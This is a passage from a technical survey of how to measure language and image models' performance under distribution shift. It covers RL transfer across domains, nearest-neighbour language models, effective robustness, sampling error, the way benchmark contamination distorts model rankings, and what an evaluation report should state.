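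Part of the gap in Hou and colleagues' smaller experiments again seems to come from answer format. MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten options, so random guessing would score at least 10% on average. One of the SFT models scored 1.1%, compared with 9.2% for the untrained model and 45.7% for the RL model. Reporting the share of unreadable answers next to each score would show how much of a cross-domain drop comes from format.

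### The base model and the choice of source

The same training can help one model and harm another. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma 3 12B with RL on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. The two models' scores moved in opposite directions on 8 of the 14 benchmarks outside mathematics. Qwen's planning score rose from 54.3 to 66.1, while Gemma's fell from 69.3 to 65.0. Qwen's score for using software tools fell from 30.9 to 22.7, while Gemma's rose from 43.3 to 52.6.

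Gemma had already learned to follow instructions and Qwen had not, so Qwen had more to gain from learning to answer properly. Cheng and colleagues propose another explanation, that RL mostly changes how often a model uses each strategy it already has. In 16 answers to the same question, Qwen used an average of 3.24 different strategies before RL and 2.66 after. If the target task needs a strategy that training has made rare, the score falls.

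Studies of other source domains suggest that the choice of source sometimes makes little difference. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with reinforcement learning on 5,000 prompts, either mathematics problems with checkable answers or everyday chat requests. A second model, trained on human preferences, scored the chat responses.

| Training | MATH500 (mathematics) | HumanEval (programming) | AlpacaEval 2 (open-ended requests) |
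|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| RL on mathematics | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| RL on chat | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

Chat training improved performance in mathematics almost as much as mathematics training did, but mathematics training helped far less with open-ended requests. Better formatting explains little of the gain on MATH500, because formatting errors accounted for only 1.8 points of the untrained model's mistakes.

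*When Domains Interact* (2026) reports a similar asymmetry for the same base model. RL on any of four domains raised its MATH500 accuracy by about 20 points, while its scores on logic problems and puzzles rose mainly after training on those domains. In *Breaking Barriers* (2025), by contrast, RL on mathematics improved mathematics scores but slightly lowered scores in other domains, and the gap widened as training continued.

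If a model's gain hardly depends on what it practised, the model has probably become better at using what it already had. Qwen's pretraining very likely included a great deal of mathematics and code, so those subjects counted as another domain only relative to the last stage of training. To test whether a model can learn something in one domain and apply it in another, testers should choose a target domain with which the base model has little experience, such as a newly invented puzzle.

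### When memorized text helps in another domain

A model that trained on the target domain at any stage can draw on what it remembers of that domain, including the rare cases that Feldman's argument is about. The Reddit posts and Amazon reviews in Miller and colleagues' tests date from 2016 or earlier, and the questions have been public since 2020. A current model may do well on these tests because it trained on the passages, the answers or both.

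Nearest-neighbour language models make this kind of memory explicit. Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, added a searchable store of text to a finished model without retraining it:

1. Run the model over a collection of text. At each word, save the model's internal state f(x), which represents the preceding context x, together with the word that came next.
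2. When predicting a new word, compute the current state and retrieve the 1,024 saved states closest to it.
3. Give each retrieved word a weight that shrinks with its distance d, and add up the weights of identical words. Scaled to sum to 1, these weights are the probabilities p_kNN.
4. Mix them with the model's own probabilities:

p(y | x) = λ · p_kNN(y | x) + (1 − λ) · p_LM(y | x)

λ sets how much the prediction relies on the store. Suppose that after "Dickens wrote", the model gives "Bleak" a probability of 0.1 and the retrieved neighbours give it 0.6. With λ = 0.65, the combined probability is 0.65 · 0.6 + 0.35 · 0.1 = 0.425.

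A model trained on about three billion tokens of Wikipedia had a perplexity of 34.84 on a collection of books. Adding a store built from other books in the collection reduced its perplexity to 20.47. A model trained on the books themselves reached 11.89, so the store closed about half the gap on a logarithmic scale. The best value of λ, the weight on the store's predictions, was 0.65 on the books but only 0.25 on Wikipedia, which makes sense because the model's own predictions are less reliable on unfamiliar text. *Adaptation Approaches for Nearest Neighbor Language Models* (2022) likewise found that the best way to adapt such models included adding a store of target text.

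The store helped most with names, facts and sentences that nearly repeat a stored one. If it held near copies of the test text, part of the gain would come from contamination. Khandelwal and colleagues held out whole books for testing, which limits this risk but doesn't rule out quotations or second editions. Anyone testing a system that retrieves text should search both its store and its training data for test items.

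Memorization causes errors when the model has stored a surface pattern of the source domain as if it were part of the task, like the shortcuts in Bayat and colleagues' theory. Yuan and colleagues found a possible case among classifiers of toxic comments that differed in size and training. The classifiers that were more accurate on ordinary comments were less accurate on altered versions of them. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the better classifiers relied more on incidental cues that the alterations removed. But the altered comments came from an attack fitted to a particular model, and the better classifiers may have done worse because they were more similar to that model.

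Lin and colleagues' deliberately wrong marking scheme gives clearer evidence, and testers can use it whenever they know which source rule a model might carry over. They mark the model's answers to the target items twice, once by the target's rule and once by the source's. A model that does badly under the target's rule but well under the source's has kept its old rule. If it does badly under both, the new items are more likely to be too hard for it.

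## Comparing models by their scores under shift

Once several models have taken the same tests, a tester has an in-distribution score and an OOD score for each and usually wants to rank them. Three summaries are common:

- the OOD score by itself
- the gap, which is the in-distribution score minus the OOD score
- effective robustness, which is the OOD score minus the score one would expect from the model's in-distribution score, judging by other models

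Suppose a group of reference models lies on the line OOD score = 1.5 · (in-distribution score) − 55, and two new models score as follows.

| Model | In-distribution | OOD | Gap | Expected OOD | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 80 | 10 | 80 | 0 |
| B | 80 | 68 | 12 | 65 | +3 |

Model A has a higher OOD score than model B and a smaller gap between its in-distribution and OOD scores, but B has higher effective robustness. B's OOD score is 3 points above that of a typical model with the same in-distribution score, while A's is exactly typical. For typical models, the gap shrinks from 15 points at an in-distribution score of 80 to 10 points at 90, so a model can narrow its gap just by getting better at the task.

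The OOD score and the gap can also rank models differently. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which one model's accuracy falls from 80% to 75% and another's from 90% to 76%. The second model has a much larger gap but still gets slightly more of the OOD items right.

The OOD score is usually the most useful measure for someone choosing a model, because it estimates how often the model will be right. Effective robustness is more useful to researchers who want to know whether a training method does anything beyond making a model better at the task. But a method can have high effective robustness even if it lowers the OOD score. Taori and colleagues found that image classifiers trained to resist adversarial changes had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on a set of video frames. For one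 common architecture, however, such training lowered accuracy on those frames by 8.5 points on average. They therefore recommend also reporting the change in OOD score that a method causes, which they call relative robustness.

### The linear relation between scores

Taori and colleagues introduced effective robustness in a study of 204 classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They defined it as

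effective robustness = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is model f's accuracy on the standard test, acc₂ is its accuracy on the shifted test, and β gives the expected shifted accuracy for any standard accuracy. β comes from a line fitted to 78 models trained without special measures for robustness. On a newly collected version of the ImageNet test, the line explained almost all the variation between these models. Most of the training methods meant to improve robustness left models on or near the line, but training on larger and more varied data sometimes raised them above it.

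*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found similar lines for many other image datasets. Between CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures, and a later imitation of it, the line explained 99.7% of the variance across 1,060 models. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line.

The relation does not always hold. On tissue images from a new hospital, models with 95% in-distribution accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, the level of guessing, to 95%. Effective robustness means little here, because the in-distribution score is a poor guide to the score under shift. Yuan and colleagues' classifiers of toxic comments are an exception among language models, because they did worse on altered comments as they got better on ordinary ones.

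Both teams fitted their lines on a transformed scale. Accuracy cannot go below 0% or above 100%, but a straight line can. The line in the example predicts an OOD score of −10 for a model that scores 30 in-distribution. Equal gains in accuracy also mean different things at different levels. Going from 50% to 55% removes a tenth of a model's errors, while going from 90% to 95% removes half of them. A common remedy is the logit transformation:

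logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x))

The logit transformation stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so the first of these gains counts as 0.20 and the second as 0.75. A line on the logit scale that passes through the same expected scores for A and B predicts 18% for the model that scores 30%. Miller and colleagues used the probit transformation, which has a similar effect. The tester reads the expected score off the line, converts it back to a percentage, and subtracts it from the actual score.

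### Sampling error

If the OOD test has 500 items, the standard error of B's score of 68% is

√(0.68 · 0.32 / 500) = 0.021

or 2.1 points. A 95% confidence interval extends about twice as far, so B's score is uncertain by about 4 points either way. Its advantage of 3 points in effective robustness is therefore not established.

The uncertainty is even larger if the in-distribution test also has 500 items. B's in-distribution score then has a standard error of 1.8 points, which becomes 2.7 points in the expected OOD score when multiplied by the slope of 1.5. Together, the two errors make B's effective robustness uncertain by almost 7 points either way, even if the line is exactly right. Reducing that to 3 points would require about 2,500 items in each test.

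The difference between two models' OOD scores is easier to establish if both answered the same items. Suppose model A scores 12 points higher than model B. Treating their scores as independent makes this difference uncertain by 5.4 points. If only A was right on 80 of the items and only B was right on 20, counting these disagreements directly reduces the uncertainty to 3.8 points. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends this kind of question-by-question comparison. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that controlled experiments can detect differences several times smaller by also averaging several answers to each question.

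These formulas assume many independent items. Paraphrases of one question are not independent, so *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions to estimate the uncertainty. It cites a study by Messing, which found that the standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40 to 60% too small. For tests with fewer than a few hundred items, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends Bayesian intervals or other methods designed for small samples, because the usual intervals and simple resampling are unreliable.

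### The relation in question answering

Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, tested over 350 models with 11 million to 175 billion parameters. They used SQuAD as the in-distribution test. Their out-of-distribution score was the average F1 on 15 other datasets, including the four that Miller, Krauth and colleagues built from Wikipedia, news, Reddit and Amazon text.

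Among models adapted in the same way, the SQuAD score predicted the average out-of-distribution score well. Architecture made no visible difference for models fine-tuned on SQuAD in the standard way, which adds a new output layer that marks where the answer starts and ends. Size was not strongly related to effective robustness either. Methods that train only a small set of weights followed the same trend as full fine-tuning, and so did two methods designed to improve robustness.

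Three kinds of models were above the line:

- models that received only the passage and the question
- models that also received one or four worked examples in the prompt
- models fine-tuned on a few examples to write out the answer, without a new output layer

Models with the new output layer stayed near the line even when trained on only a few examples. For GPT-style models that wrote out their answers, effective robustness fell as the number of training examples grew from 16 to 1,024. The best fully fine-tuned model scored more than 10 points higher on SQuAD than the best model with worked examples in its prompt, but the two models did about equally well on the other datasets. Testing only on SQuAD would therefore have greatly exaggerated the advantage of fine-tuning.

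Results differed across the datasets in this average. On the new Wikipedia questions, nearly all models did about as well as on SQuAD. On SearchQA, which pairs quiz questions with search results, a better SQuAD score brought a smaller gain, and most of the prompted models lost their advantage. On DROP, which requires arithmetic and other reasoning about a passage, scores rose quickly only among models that scored above about 70 on SQuAD.

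The prompted models' high effective robustness is partly a result of how the measure is defined, because SQuAD is in-distribution only for the models fine-tuned on it. Fine-tuning can raise a model's SQuAD score more than its other scores. A prompted model doesn't get that increase, so the OOD score expected from its SQuAD score is lower and it looks more robust.

Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, showed that this problem can reverse a conclusion. They compared image models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs. With ImageNet as the in-distribution test, the YFCC models looked more robust, and with a test drawn from YFCC, the ImageNet models did. Their remedy is to predict the OOD score from both in-distribution scores, x₁ and x₂:

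logit(expected OOD score) = w₁ · logit(x₁) + w₂ · logit(x₂) + b

In a similar comparison between models trained on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, the method lowered the ImageNet models' average effective robustness on one test from 3.9 points to 0.6. Applying it to language models would require a test set that matches each model's pretraining data, and most developers keep that data secret.

### Tests on newer language models

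Studies from 2025 and 2026 have tested the relation on open models, mostly small ones. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, used losses instead of accuracies and over 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. They fitted the curve

L_test ≈ K · (L_val − E_val)^κ + E_test

L_val is the loss on held-out web text, L_test is the loss on the right answers to benchmark questions, and the two E terms are the lowest losses the model could reach. K and κ set the curve's slope and shape. Model size, training settings and even a very different architecture hardly moved the curve, but changing the pretraining data moved it a lot.

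Two Llama models with about 417 million parameters each had the same average loss of 3.58 on five collections of text. On five benchmarks, the model trained on FineWeb-Edu, a set of web pages chosen for their educational content, had an average loss of 4.04, while the model trained on C4, a general web collection, had an average loss of 4.78. More than four fifths of the difference came from MMLU, so the FineWeb-Edu model's lower loss may reflect familiarity with that benchmark's subjects or format more than a general advantage.

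*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) found that models with different pretraining data did fall on the same line in question answering and text classification after fine-tuning on the same task. The two results are compatible, because shared fine-tuning may make models more alike. Together, the results suggest that a reference line drawn from fine-tuned models is a poor standard for prompted ones.

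The same paper also estimates the line without labelled OOD data, by measuring how often pairs of models give the same answer on each test. If the models are varied enough, these agreement rates follow nearly the same line as the accuracies. For models fine-tuned from different random starting points, the estimated scores were off by an average of 3.5% on the Reddit questions and 6.3% on the Amazon ones.

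Effective robustness on one OOD test may not carry over to another. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OPT and OLMo 2 models with up to 32 billion parameters on small samples of SNLI or MNLI, two inference datasets. At many points during training, they compared each model's scores on seven other datasets with the scores predicted from its in-distribution score. A model that did better than predicted on one dataset sometimes did better than predicted on another and sometimes did worse, and the pattern differed between models.

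Some of this inconsistency is probably noise. After training on SNLI, OPT 30B scored 86.0% on MNLI but 49.7% on PAWS, where guessing would give 50%. Scores that stay near chance have little real variation to compare. PAWS also consists of sentence pairs that may be paraphrases, so its labels don't mean quite the same thing as SNLI's. The inconsistency is still a good reason to use several OOD tests.

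Rankings can also change greatly between tests. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) compared open models' ranks on common-sense tests and practical tasks, and a typical model's rank differed by six or seven places.

The reference models should also cover a wide range of scores. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026), a study of image models, measured robustness in two ways, as effective robustness and as the OOD score divided by the in-distribution score. The ratio correlated with a measure of training maturity at +0.98, while effective robustness correlated with it at between −0.56 and −0.85. The paper treats the effective robustness result only as a check, because its 24 reference models all scored between 82.5% and 89.3% in-distribution, too narrow a range to determine the line.

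### How contamination changes the ranking

Contamination can change a model's rank even if it adds only a few points to one score. The table shows how model B's results change if it has memorized the answers to some test items. Model A's gap is still 10 and its effective robustness is still 0.

| Contaminated test | B in-distribution | B OOD | Gap | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 80 | 68 | 12 | +3 |
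| In-distribution | 84 | 68 | 16 | −3 |
| OOD | 80 | 72 | 8 | +7 |
| Both | 84 | 72 | 12 | +1 |

If contamination adds 4 points to B's in-distribution score, it lowers B's effective robustness by 6 points, because the line has a slope of 1.5. This puts B behind A, even though B does no worse on OOD items than before. If contamination adds 4 points to B's OOD score instead, B's gap becomes smaller than A's. If it adds 4 points to both scores, the gap is the same as with clean tests, so a normal gap does not show that the scores are clean.

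Contaminated reference models also distort the comparison. If contamination raises all their in-distribution scores by 4 points, the fitted line becomes OOD = 1.5 · (in-distribution score) − 61, and a clean model of ordinary robustness appears to have an effective robustness of +6. This could easily happen with an old public benchmark that most models have trained on.

Newly written items from the same kind of source can reveal an inflated in-distribution score. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, had people write 1,205 problems to match GSM8K. In 15 minutes, other people solved an average of 4.4 of the new problems and 4.1 of the old ones, so the new problems were probably no harder. Some models' accuracy was up to 8% lower on the new set, and the drop tended to be larger for models that gave GSM8K's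 own text a higher probability. The leading models of the time showed little or no drop. For models that had memorized part of GSM8K, the score on the new set is the better measure of in-distribution performance.

A model can look more robust after it forgets test problems it had memorized. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) added copies of the MATH test set to the pretraining data of models with up to 344 million parameters. Further fine-tuning on MATH's training problems could then lower the test score, apparently because it overwrote the memorized problems. If the OOD score stayed the same, the gap between the two scores would shrink and effective robustness would rise, even though the model handled new problems no better.

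### What to report

For a reader to check a comparison, the report of a test should state:

- The reference distribution, and a measured distance between it and the test set. Seegmiller and Preum criticize earlier evaluations for assuming a shift without measuring it.
- The exact model versions, prompts, reasoning settings and tools, and the date of the test.
- Both scores for every model, the number of items, the scoring rule, and the shares of refusals and unreadable answers.
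- Confidence intervals, and question-by-question differences for any claim that one model is better than another.
- For effective robustness, the reference models with their scores and training data, the scale, the fitted line and how well it fits.
- How people checked the labels, and how well people or a model trained on the target data did on the same items.
- For an adversarial test, what the attacker could see, how many queries it made and how many edits people rejected. For a temporal test, the dates of the items and the latest known date in each model's training data.
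- How the tester searched for contamination, what counted as a match and what the search found. If the training data is secret, the report should say so.

Outside testers often cannot measure train-test overlap themselves. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2024), in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, found that only 9 of 30 models had published overlap figures or open training data. They want developers to publish one or the other whenever they report results on a public test.

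Publishing the test items makes a result easier to check but can contaminate the training data of later models. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) recommends keeping some items back for future tests. A tester can still publish which of those items each model got right, identifying the items by number only, so that readers can recompute the differences between models.
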